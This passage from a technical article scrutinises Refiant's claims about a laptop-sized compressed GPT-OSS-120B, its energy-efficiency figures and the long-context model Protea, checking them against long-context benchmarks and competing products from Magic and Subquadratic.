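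In their experiments, accuracy also fell when the model looked at too few neighbours. The image classifier, which divides each picture into 197 pieces, was right 91.4% of the time when every piece could attend to all the others. Before any retraining, it scored 90.4% with 64 keys per piece, 86.2% with 16 and 67.1% with four. The selective versions ran 2.5 to 5.6 times slower than the ordinary model, partly because the ordinary model had highly optimised attention software. There is also little work to save at 197 pieces, and the selective versions should compare better on longer inputs. But skipping tokens saves energy only if it also shortens the running time.

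### Fitting GPT-OSS-120B into a laptop

Refiant has described its compression of GPT-OSS-120B in more detail than any other result. In April the company said the compressed model ran on a MacBook Pro with 12 GB of memory, alongside a second AI model, and kept 95% to 99% of its "fidelity" while using over 80% less energy. TechCabal also reported 12 GB. In its July press release, Refiant said the laptop had 18 GB, although SiliconANGLE still reported 12 GB that day. Apple has sold a MacBook Pro with 18 GB, so perhaps 18 GB was the machine's total and 12 GB was the share left for the model. That is a guess, and Refiant should have explained such a large difference.

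Laptops can already run models of this size. Consumer laptops with 128 GB of memory can run models of nearly 200 billion parameters, according to Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025). Refiant's claim stands out for the small amount of memory involved.

Twelve gigabytes is 96 billion bits, or 0.8 bits for each of the 116.8 billion weights, and 18 GB allows 1.2 bits per weight. These figures leave no room for the operating system, the cache or the second model. A single bit can distinguish only two values, such as plus and minus, so at 0.8 bits per weight the laptop could not store even a separate sign for every weight.

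OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B with its expert weights already quantized, so most of the easy reductions in size had been made before Refiant started. The experts hold 98% of the model's weights. Each expert weight is stored in 4 bits, enough for 16 values, and each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The model takes up 65 GB. The 80 GB that Refiant gives as the normal requirement is the memory of the processor OpenAI intended it to run on. Shrinking the model from 65 GB to 12 GB is therefore a 5.4-fold reduction, and shrinking it to 18 GB is a 3.6-fold one.

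Other developers have published smaller versions of GPT-OSS-120B. A model page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists a 3-bit version at about 43 GB, described as "lossy but small", and a 2-bit version at about 31 GB. Two bits can be enough for a good model. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* ranks a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with much of the model stored at around two bits, as the smartest open model that a 128 GB MacBook Pro can run. It scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, compared with 33 for GPT-OSS-120B.

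The other obvious way to shrink the model is to remove experts. In *gpt-oss-78b*, Myric dropped the least-used third of the experts from every layer, leaving about 79 billion weights. The table also includes a hypothetical version of that model, stored as compactly as the published 2-bit model.

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | Weights kept | Average bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release | 117 billion | 4.5 | 65 GB |
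| Published 3-bit version | 117 billion | 2.9 | 43 GB |
| Published 2-bit version | 117 billion | 2.1 | 31 GB |
| Myric's selection at 2.1 bits (hypothetical) | 79 billion | 2.1 | 21 GB |
| Refiant's, if it fills 18 GB | 117 billion | 1.2 | 18 GB |
| Refiant's, if it fills 12 GB | 117 billion | 0.8 | 12 GB |

Refiant would have had to drop about 80 of the 128 experts in each layer to reach 12 GB at 2.1 bits per weight. That would leave about 45 billion parameters, so calling the result a compressed 120-billion-parameter model would be generous. When an expert is missing, the model sends the token to the next-best one. Performance on common tasks may barely drop, particularly after retraining. Abilities that depend on rarely used experts, perhaps a less common language or a specialised field of law, may disappear without changing the average score much.

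Refiant could also have left most of the weights on the laptop's drive. Each token needs only four experts per layer, so the software can load only those into memory. Cult of Mac reports that a developer named Woods used this method to run a 209 GB model, compressed to 120 GB, on a 48 GB MacBook Pro at more than 5.5 tokens per second. For GPT-OSS-120B, the experts needed for one token take up about 1.9 GB. A drive that reads 6 GB per second could supply them three times a second, so OpenAI's original model might generate three tokens per second on a 12 GB machine with no further compression. If Refiant did this, customers could learn little about its algorithm from the 12 GB figure. The method would also affect energy use, because the laptop would draw power while waiting for the drive, which would be most of the time.

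The significance of Refiant's claim of 95% to 99% fidelity depends on the test. OpenAI also released a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which takes up about 14 GB and runs on machines with 16 GB of memory. It gets 97% of the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 95% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. A developer could therefore come close to Refiant's fidelity range on these tests by downloading the smaller model. But the smaller model gets only 73% of the larger one's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools, and 36% on the hard part of the medical test HealthBench. Refiant's result would be impressive if it held on tests like these last two.

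The energy figures in the April release are inconsistent. "Over 80%" less energy means at least a fivefold improvement, but the release also claims up to a hundredfold improvement over data-centre hardware, which would be 99% less. It gives the laptop's efficiency as about 3,000 tokens per kilowatt-hour, or three per watt-hour, while VoLo Earth puts today's frontier models at 150 to 370 per watt-hour. Taken literally, these figures mean Refiant's laptop was 50 to 120 times less efficient than the data centres, when the release claims it was more efficient.

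In April, SiliconANGLE instead gave the figure as 3,000 tokens per hour, which would be a measure of speed, and a slow one at less than one token per second. Most likely, someone wrote "kilowatt-hour" when they meant "watt-hour". At 3,000 tokens per watt-hour, the laptop would be 8 to 20 times as efficient as VoLo Earth's baseline, and a laptop drawing 30 watts would write 25 tokens per second, which is plausible.

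Refiant took its measurements in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Radio interference has little effect on how much electricity a laptop uses, so the cage adds less rigour than the release implies. But it would block Wi-Fi, which gives some assurance that the computation ran on the laptop.

### What VoLo Earth tested

VoLo Earth also commissioned its own test before it invested. It reports that Refiant's system was 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as three leading models, with no loss of accuracy, and needed 3 to 6 GB of memory where comparable models need 64 to 80 GB. When the input grew from 128,000 tokens to one million, the system's "energy draw" rose by less than 8%. The firm would have expected the energy draw of a standard model to grow four- to fivefold.

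VoLo Earth Ventures calls the benchmarking independent. It brought in an unnamed senior engineer from a major cloud provider and its "quantitative partners" at Voloridge. It says they supplied guidelines for measurement and evaluation, but Gutta, Refiant's chief technology officer, ran the eight-hour session.

The investor also has an interest in the result. It led the seed round with money from its $135 million second fund, as ImpactAlpha reports, and published the figures in a post about why it had invested. A fund has good reason to test carefully before it invests and to publish the most flattering numbers afterwards. The post does not include the measurements, the tasks or the names of the three rival models.

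The way a test is set up can produce a gap of 10 to 100 times. A data-centre processor works most efficiently when it serves many requests together, because it can load each weight once and use it for all of them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from one request to 64 at a time on a single H100 cut the same model's energy use per token by a factor of 43 to 47. In those tests, a model with 32 billion parameters also used nearly three times as much energy per token as one with 8 billion. If VoLo Earth's testers sent the rival models one request at a time, much of Refiant's advantage could have come from that.

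Estimates for GPT-OSS-120B vary even more widely. Hugging Face measured 1.84 watt-hours for a 25-token answer on eight older NVIDIA A100 processors, or about 265 joules per token. *Token Arena* (2026) estimates 6.5 joules per token on a specialised Cerebras system serving a single user, and 0.18 joules when many users share the system. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, but tests on ordinary hardware give a similar result for shared use. SemiAnalysis reports 5,280 tokens per second from one H100, or 0.13 joules per token at the chip's rated 700 watts.

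VoLo Earth's baseline of 150 to 370 tokens per watt-hour works out at 10 to 24 joules per token. If the three rivals used that much energy, a hundredfold improvement would bring Refiant to between 0.1 and 0.24 joules per token, about what GPT-OSS-120B already achieves on a busy server. The comparison also depends on which equipment the tester counts. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts AI processors' share of a data centre's power at 50% to 70%, so counting the rest can double a rival's figure.

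The memory figure suggests that VoLo Earth did not test the compressed GPT-OSS-120B, or at least not with all its weights in memory. Fitting that model into 3 to 6 GB would allow only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per weight. A smaller model would fit the figure better, since 6 GB could hold about 12 billion weights at 4 bits each. The system also can't have kept a conventional cache for the long input. At one million tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's cache takes 37 GB, and would still take more than 9 GB if stored at 4 bits per number.

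The growth of less than 8% is the most relevant result for Protea and the hardest to interpret. One million tokens is 7.8 times as many as 128,000, so even if the energy per token stays constant, reading the longer input should take 7.8 times as much energy, an increase of about 680%. An 8% increase in the total would mean the system did almost no extra work for 872,000 extra tokens.

VoLo Earth may have measured energy per token. It expected a fourfold to fivefold increase for standard models, which is close to the per-token growth for GPT-OSS-120B and far below the growth in total computation. By the operation counts for that model, average computation per prompt token grows 5.4 times between those two lengths, and the memory the processor must read to write each new token grows 4.3 times, while total computation for the prompt grows 42 times. If so, Refiant's system processes long text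 with almost constant energy per token, as recurrent designs and sliding windows do. That would be a real advantage over standard attention, though other developers have it too.

"Draw" usually means power, measured in watts. If it does here, the result would be much weaker, because a busy processor uses about the same power whether it runs for a minute or an hour. The longer input could have taken eight or even fifty times as long without raising the wattage. But the expected fourfold increase would make no sense under that reading, because a standard model can't push a fully loaded chip to four times its power.

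A third possibility is that the 8% refers to the whole request and the system does not fully process every token. It might search the text first and pass only the relevant parts to a small model. Such a system would need little memory, since a million tokens of plain text is about 4 MB, and its energy use would barely rise with the length of the input. This would fit VoLo Earth's phrase about routing computation selectively, but it would also be close to the searching and splitting that Refiant says Protea makes unnecessary.

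Publishing a few more numbers would settle the question. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) shows, with measurements on H100 and H200 processors, that energy per request and energy per token can move in opposite directions. A longer answer, for instance, uses more energy in total but spreads the fixed portion over more tokens. The paper recommends reporting both figures, along with the speed, the number of simultaneous requests and the input and output lengths. VoLo Earth gives only the input lengths and one energy figure in its post, without stating whether that figure is per request or per token.

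If the figure is per token, reading 10 million tokens would take far less energy than with standard attention. The energy per token would be about 9% higher than at one million tokens if it rises by 8% each time the input grows 7.8-fold, or about 76% higher if it rises by a fixed amount for each added token. However, VoLo Earth mentions accuracy only in the comparison with the three leading models and gives no accuracy result for the million-token input.

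It is also unclear how the system VoLo Earth tested relates to Protea. VoLo Earth published its results around the time of the April funding announcement, in which Refiant said its compression results dated from the end of 2025. The July release presents Protea as a product of the same nature-inspired approach, but neither Refiant nor its investor has said that Protea contains the compressed GPT-OSS-120B or the tested system.

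## Whether a model uses everything in its window

Processing a million tokens on little electricity is useful only if the model uses them. Refiant says Protea does, because it "successfully tackles" the lost-in-the-middle problem. That problem is well documented, but a model without it could still do badly on an archive because there are other kinds of failure.

Suppose a company submits 400 supplier contracts. The model needs a window large enough to hold them all. It also has to find a given fact anywhere in them, such as the notice period in a courier firm's contract. Reasoning over scattered facts is harder still. To list the suppliers whose notice period is shorter than their delivery time, the model has to find two clauses in each of the 400 contracts and pair them correctly.

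A customer needs to know a model's usable length, which is the longest input on which it still does a given task well. A model may have a usable length of a million tokens for looking up a notice period but a much shorter one for comparing contracts.

### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave the problem its name. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel prize in physics, and built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer. The others were decoys that a search program had picked because they looked relevant. The researchers then moved the useful passage up and down the list. With 20 passages, two of the models scored as follows:

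| Place of the useful passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the useful passage | 88.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 2.3 points lower with the answer in tenth place than with no passages. With so many questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so chance could explain part of that difference but not the 22-point gap between first and tenth place. The prompts averaged about 3,000 tokens, and Protea's largest window is more than three thousand times as long.

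A flat curve isn't enough to show that a model uses everything in its window. Claude-1.3's score varied by only four points with the position of the useful passage, but at every position the decoys kept it at least 16 points below its score with that passage alone.

A longer window did not help either. GPT-3.5-Turbo also came in a version that accepted 16,000 tokens, four times as many as the standard version, and the two scored almost identically on prompts that fitted both.

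In a second experiment, the models had to look up one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs. The accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position in the list. When Liu and colleagues put the question before the list as well as after it, accuracy rose to 100%. A model of this type processes text only forwards, so when the question comes only at the end, the model processes the whole list before it reaches the code it has to look up. Repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

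Liu and colleagues also proposed that anyone who claims a model uses long input robustly should show that its best and worst scores across positions are close together. That standard applies to Refiant's claim about the lost middle.

### Single facts in newer models

For simple facts, the effect has since faded. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025), who works at Google, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the script of the television series *Friends*. McKinnon spread 20 invented snippets of dialogue evenly through the script, including one in which Monica names honey lavender as her favourite ice cream. The model correctly answered all 26 questions about the snippets at each of seven script lengths. The longest filled 92% of its window of about a million tokens.

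This is a needle test, with the snippets as needles and the script as the haystack. The test is small, so even 26 right answers out of 26 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%. It is also easy, because the questions reuse words from the snippets and no other passage in the script could be mistaken for them. McKinnon limits the conclusion to simple questions of fact, but other results support it. By April 2026, nearly every leading model with a window above 100,000 tokens scored about 100% on the single-needle test, according to a set of online notes called *Long-context benchmarks*.

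Other models could already find single facts anywhere in a million tokens when Protea appeared in July 2026. Doing so reliably in 10 million tokens would still be notable.

### Why the middle suffers

One explanation is that early tokens have more influence because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. An untrained model spreads its attention about evenly, so each token's output is roughly an average over that token and those before it. In a text of ten tokens, the first token contributes to all ten averages, the fifth to six and the last only to its own. The next layer averages these averages, which further increases the influence of the early tokens.

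Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works this out exactly. In the simplest case, after H layers of even averaging, a token's influence on the last token is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) ÷ (H−1)!

where x is the token's position as a fraction of the text, and a value of 1 would be an even share. After four layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has about 16 times an even share, and a token halfway through has about an eighteenth of one. More layers make the imbalance worse. The end of the text escapes because of residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. The last token thus carries its own content all the way up. The result is a U-shaped curve before the model has learned anything.

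Position signals, such as the rotations that GPT-OSS-120B uses, change the shape of the curve. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses how these signals interact with forward-only attention. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues add residual connections to the analysis and get broad profiles that are often, but not always, U-shaped.

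Training can counteract this starting point, and Chowdhury doesn't claim otherwise. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the problem to training data from which a model rarely learns that any position may hold the crucial detail. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on invented questions, whose answers lay in short segments scattered through texts of up to 32,000 tokens, considerably reduced the drop in performance in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports a similar improvement in the Chinese model Hunyuan-A13B. Early in its training on long texts, the model was worst at predicting answers that lay 30% to 80% of the way in, but further training narrowed the gap.

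Alibaba's Qwen3 models still lose passages in the middle, and *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes a way to flatten the curve while the model runs by strengthening attention to those passages. Strengthening attention everywhere did not help and sometimes made results slightly worse, so the user needs to know roughly where the relevant text is.

A small company could therefore plausibly have reduced the problem with suitable training, though all of this work used inputs far shorter than 10 million tokens. Protea might also have a different weakness. *HELMET* (2024) tested models at up to 128,000 tokens and found that they favoured the most recent text and, on long inputs, often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. Even if it avoided the U-shape, a model with a fixed-size memory would be prone to losing early text, since later text overwrites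 it.

### Decoys and paraphrases

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with needles at 11 depths. Like McKinnon, it found no notable effect of position, but accuracy fell as the input grew, even though the question and the needle stayed the same. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work poorly, but it released its code, so others can check the experiments.

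The decline was steeper when the question and the needle had less in common. In an extreme example from another test, NoLiMa, the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to connect the museum with its location, Helsinki, to find the relevant sentence.

Decoys also made the models less accurate. In one haystack, the needle was a college classmate's advice to write every week, and Chroma added similar sentences, such as a professor's advice to write every day. Four decoys lowered accuracy more than one did, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to respond that no answer could be found, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Business archives are full of similar decoys, such as superseded drafts, last year's price list, and copies of a clause with one number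 changed.

The models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystack than when it left them in order. Chroma has no firm explanation for this. If the pattern holds for newer models, coherent documents are harder for them to search than shuffled sentences.

Chroma also compared long and short versions of the same task, using records of chats between a user and an assistant. The full records averaged 113,000 tokens, and the short versions kept only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did clearly better on the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat didn't include dates for a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, though it included both.

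These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones do better on some long-input tests. The comparison between long and short versions is still the right one to request from Refiant, because it separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the question.

### RULER, MRCR and BABILong

Several tests require a model to do more than find one sentence. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes one of them, RULER, as having 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing a chain of references, gathering information from across the text, and answering questions. In a tracing task, one line might set X1 to 48213, a line hundreds of pages later might set X2 equal to X1, and another might set X3 equal to X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 48213.

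*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that one model's RULER score at one million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.0 after further training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. A short extra round of training on long texts brought it back to 81.0. Refiant retrains other people's models, and if it retrained its compressed versions on short texts, it could have damaged the long-context ability that Protea depends on, although the loss would be repairable.

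MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) uses a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times. The user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times, among many other requests, and then ask the model to repeat the third poem. All eight poems match the description, so the model has to keep track of their order. The grader measures how closely the reply matches the original poem, so a score of 90% doesn't necessarily mean that nine out of ten replies were perfect.

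Scores on the eight-request version changed quickly in 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models in March, CodingFleet reproduces a later table from OpenAI, and OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has the newest figures.

| Model | MRCR score near one million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
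| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The GPT scores cover inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens. All of these models accept about a million tokens, but the table shows that their usable lengths differ widely. With 80% as the pass mark, the usable length on this task was about 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, about 512,000 for GPT-5.5, and the whole tested range for GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs.

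Refiant said in its July release that the most capable models struggle beyond a few hundred thousand tokens, and SiliconANGLE repeated this as background. That was fair at the time for most of the models in the table, but two months later it was no longer true of the best model on this test.

Progress has been uneven, though. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor, although the two figures may come from different test settings. Good general scores also don't guarantee that a cheaper or more efficient model handles long input well. Luna, a budget model, comes close to the flagship Sol on many tasks but scored 41.3% on MRCR against Sol's 91.5%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

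The BABILong benchmark, which ATLAS's developers ran at 10 million tokens, scatters simple facts through the text of books. For example, the text might include "Mary picked up the apple" and, thousands of pages later, "Mary went to the garden." To answer where the apple is, the model has to combine both sentences and account for any later move.

Few independent testers use inputs close to 10 million tokens. Mai and Attia's leaderboard at Stanford CRFM, a university centre for research on large models, covered ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. It capped inputs at 128,000 tokens, just over 1% of the largest advertised window, so that every model got the same questions.

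### Conversations of up to 10 million tokens

BEAM comes closer to what Refiant advertises. To build it, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025, *Beyond a Million Tokens*) used language models to write 100 long conversations between a user and an assistant, ten of them about 10 million tokens long. Each follows one invented person through events such as a job search or a long trip. Human reviewers checked the 2,000 questions, which cover ten abilities. Some questions ask for a plain fact, and others ask for a summary, the order of events or the latest version of a fact that has changed. Others test whether the model notices contradictions. For example, a user might say early on that they have never flown and much later describe a flight. When asked whether the user has ever flown, the model should point out the conflict.

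A language model grades most answers against a checklist, giving each required point 0, 0.5 or 1. Llama-4-Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, averaged 0.24 at 100,000 tokens and 0.26 at one million. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.24 to 0.20, and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano from 0.24 to 0.19. The low scores at 100,000 tokens are more striking than the changes between that length and one million, although Tavakoli and colleagues stress that models struggle as conversations lengthen.

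Scores varied widely by ability. At one million tokens, Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.49 on plain facts, 0.21 on summaries, 0.17 on questions that combine several facts and 0.05 on contradictions. A needle test would have measured only something like the recall of plain facts.

At 10 million tokens the averages fell to between 0.10 and 0.13. These scores are weak evidence of how well models read at that length, because none of the models tested could accept so much text. Each saw only the latest part that fitted its window. Tavakoli and colleagues left out Llama 4 Scout, which does accept 10 million tokens, because it needed too much computing power. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* reports a later score of 48.6 out of 100, but this doesn't measure reading at full length either, because it comes from memory software that gives the model about 7,000 selected tokens per question. Refiant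 could use BEAM to test Protea at its full length, and could be among the first to report a score from a model that receives the whole conversation.

### Why finding does not predict comparing

A model can score almost perfectly on a needle test and still make many mistakes on a task that needs many facts. The contract comparison needs 800 clauses. A model that finds any one clause 98% of the time would miss about 16, and so could get up to 16 suppliers wrong. If it finds each clause 99.9% of the time, a rate that a needle test of ordinary size can't distinguish from 100%, its chance of finding all 800 is only about 45%. These figures assume that the misses are independent, and they leave out mistakes in the comparison itself.

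Attention is also divided among the clauses, so if all 800 matter equally, each can get at most 0.125% of a head's weight. A model that writes out its working can take the contracts one at a time, which turns the comparison into 400 small searches. This helps a lot, but it makes the answer longer and slower, and the model has to identify when to do it.

Some questions are about missing text, such as "Which contracts lack a confidentiality clause?", and missing text has no key for attention to match. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, a test of this kind, on which models also get worse as the input grows. Summaries are also difficult because the model has to judge what matters in the whole text, which it can't learn from any single passage.

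### A test for Protea

A test that would settle Refiant's claim is not hard to design. It should use the 10-million-token version at one, five and 10 million tokens, so that any difference comes from the length and not from a change of model. The test text should be an unpublished archive of real business documents, which the model can't have seen in training. The tester should plant invented facts at 11 evenly spaced points, from the start of the text to the end.

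Half of the questions should need a single fact, worded differently from the question and with one or two decoys elsewhere in the text. The other half should need linked facts. For example, one document might say that Karoo Freight handles order 4471, and another that Karoo Freight's depot is in Beaufort West. The question would be which town order 4471 leaves from. It should not include the word "depot", because a system that secretly searches the text for matching words would then find the second fact too easily. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) deals with linked facts like these. The tester should vary both their depth in the text and the distance between them.

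Two controls would complete the test. Giving the model only the relevant passages would show how well it does without the surrounding text, and giving it no text would show how often it can guess the answer.

The number of trials determines how small a weakness the test can detect. If the true accuracy is p and the tester runs n trials, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 30 trials at 90% accuracy, that is about 5.5 points. The difference between two depths has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so a drop of less than 15 points could easily be chance. Thirty trials per depth would be enough to detect the 22-point drop that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not the four-point drop in Claude-1.3.

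Pooling the depths into two groups makes the comparison more precise. The middle group has 210 trials at the seven depths from 20% to 80%, and the end group has 120 trials at the other four. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 3.4 points, so the test could detect a loss of about seven points in the middle. That seems precise enough to support a claim to have tackled the problem.

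Testing 11 depths with 30 trials each takes 330 prompts, or 3.3 billion tokens at 10 million tokens per prompt. This would cost $33,000 at the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra. On rented processors, it would cost about $3,600, based on the earlier estimate of $11 to read one full prompt with standard attention. Adding the two shorter lengths brings the total to 5.3 billion tokens, and testing linked facts with separate prompts would double that.

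The tester could use fewer tokens by planting a fact at every depth of the same text, as McKinnon did, and making 30 such texts. Testing single facts at full length would then take 300 million tokens in total, provided that Refiant keeps the cache between questions. But trials in the same text would not be independent, so the error margins would be somewhat wider.

The outcome could easily be mixed. If the model retrieved single facts equally well from every depth but got worse at retrieving linked facts as the input grew, Refiant would be right about the lost middle but wrong about "full fidelity".

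### The 100-million-token prototype

Refiant is still exploring how to benchmark its 100-million-token prototype, and cost is part of the difficulty. The same 330 prompts would total 33 billion tokens and cost $330,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price, nearly 7% of Refiant's seed round. With standard attention, a single B200 would take about 11 days to read one prompt of that length. Refiant's method presumably needs far less time, since the prototype would otherwise be barely usable.

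Checking the questions is harder. A program can plant needles in a text of any length, but someone has to verify the answer to a good question about the whole text. At 250 words a minute, a person would take 500 hours to read the 7.5 million words that fit in Protea's largest window, and 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read what fits in the prototype's. Nobody will read that much to make sure that nothing in the archive contradicts the expected answer. Test writers would have to generate the archive from a database of known facts, as BEAM does more loosely with its conversation plans, and then show that success on invented archives carries over to real ones.

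So Refiant has good reason to call the benchmarking of its prototype an open matter. The models it has released are easier to test, because the BEAM and BABILong benchmarks both reach 10 million tokens, and RULER and MRCR have published scores at one million. Running all 330 prompts of the single-fact test on the one-million-token version would cost about $3,300 at GPT-6 Astra's price.

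## Whether Protea was the first or the largest of its kind

The press release in The Green Sheet calls Protea's 10-million-token window "one of the largest ever made publicly available" and Protea itself the first product of its kind in production at this scale. An outsider can check both claims without testing how well Protea processes text, because they depend on what other companies had announced by 8 July 2026 and who could use those products.

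### Four grades of availability

Companies announce long context windows at different stages. In a laboratory demonstration, a developer reports a result for a model nobody else can use. In a private test, the developer admits selected customers, often from a waitlist. Open hosted access lets anyone sign up and send text to a model on the provider's machines. With downloadable weights, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own hardware.

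A hosted model is easier to use because the provider supplies the processors, but the provider can limit the length of the input or close the service. Users who download the weights keep them, but they may not have enough memory to use the full context window.

"Production" is a looser word. Engineers usually use it to mean that a system does real work for customers rather than running in tests. Refiant says Protea has open hosted access, but a free public website counts as production only under a broad definition.

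### Magic's 100 million tokens

Nearly two years before Protea, the company Magic announced a context window ten times as large. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (29 August 2024) introduced LTM-2-mini, a model for software development that accepts 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code.

Magic did not disclose the design of LTM-2-mini. It said that its method needs about a thousandth of the computation per output token that attention needs in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. It also said that Llama would need 638 H100 processors to store the key-value cache for 100 million tokens, while LTM-2-mini needs a small fraction of one. Llama 3.1 405B has an unusually large cache, at about 516 kilobytes per token. GPT-OSS-120B, released a year later, stores 37 kilobytes per token and would need about 46 H100s, so the saving looks smaller against a newer model.

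The company tested its design with HashHop, which it devised because it considered needle tests too easy. A sentence about two friends having coffee stands out in a novel about whales, so a model can find it while ignoring most of the novel. A HashHop prompt consists entirely of pairs of random codes, so nothing stands out and the text can't be compressed. One pair might link code A to code B and another might link B to C, and the model has to follow the chain.

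A model built on LTM-2-mini's design scored 100% at every length up to 32 million tokens, on chains of one to six steps. At 100 million tokens it scored between 85% and 95%, and 80% when it had to jump two steps without writing down the one in between. These are strong results for memory, but Magic had trained the model on random codes. A separate prototype trained on software changes was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time, and Magic conceded that the prototype did not yet write code well enough.

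Magic said in 2024 that it was training a larger version of LTM-2-mini. LLM Reference, a website that tracks AI models, lists LTM-2-mini as never released, either as a hosted service or for download. On 1 December 2026, the site's *Magic* still listed it as the company's latest model. Refiant's 100-million-token prototype is also a laboratory demonstration, and Magic's record is a reason for caution about it, because Magic had raised $515 million, about a hundred times as much as Refiant.

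### SubQ: 12 million in the laboratory, 4 million on sale

Refiant's remark that competitors had only promised such a product probably refers to Subquadratic, a start-up that launched two months before Protea. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026), suggests a product with a 12-million-token window, but in the company's own post, *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026) described 12 million tokens as a "research result". The model that customers could apply to use, in a private test, was named SubQ 1M-Preview. It scored 65.9 on MRCR, the test with nearly identical requests, while the research model scored 83.

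Subquadratic released more detail in June. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, describes how they started from an existing open-weight model with a 262,000-token window and replaced its attention with a form of sparse attention. In their version, the computation needed to choose which tokens to read also grows only in proportion to length. They don't disclose how the model chooses those tokens. They extended the window in stages to two million tokens and did most of the further training on texts of one million tokens.

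At 12 million tokens, six times the longest training text, the model found a planted code in 49 of 50 trials while attending to only about one in 770 pairs of tokens. With one miss in 50, the true error rate could be as high as 9%. The test also has the weakness that Magic pointed out, which is that a random code stands out in ordinary prose. Ramirez and colleagues also ran into numerical problems with 16-bit arithmetic above about eight million tokens.

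It is less clear which model achieved the score. The technical report credits SubQ-1.1-Small. Subquadratic hired the data company Appen to check its results, and *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) attributes the scores at six and 12 million tokens to a "nano" variant. Customers who tried SubQ-1.1-Small may therefore have used a different model from the one tested at 12 million tokens.

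When Protea appeared, SubQ was still in private testing. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) mentions "select design partners" and a plan to release models of two to 12 million tokens later in the year. In November the company's website still listed its long-context language model as early access. The only model Subquadratic offered openly was Snap, which has a window of 384,000 tokens and makes simple decisions such as choosing a tool.

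The language model went on general sale on 2 December 2026 with a context window of four million tokens, a third of the figure in the May headline. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens. This is better evidence than a single-needle retrieval test because RULER also includes tracing and counting tasks. The model takes 10.3 seconds to begin an answer at one million tokens and 45 seconds at four million. Four times the text therefore takes 4.4 times as long, which is close to the proportional growth the company claims. Subquadratic charges $0.10 per million input tokens, so a full window costs 40 cents.

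In *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, Dotson (2026) asked why the window had shrunk. Alex Whedon, by then the chief executive, answered that customers needed time to get used to such a large window. The businesses Subquadratic works with typically kept to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. This is a sensible commercial reason, but a company might also give it if its model became unreliable at 12 million tokens.

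### Llama 4 Scout

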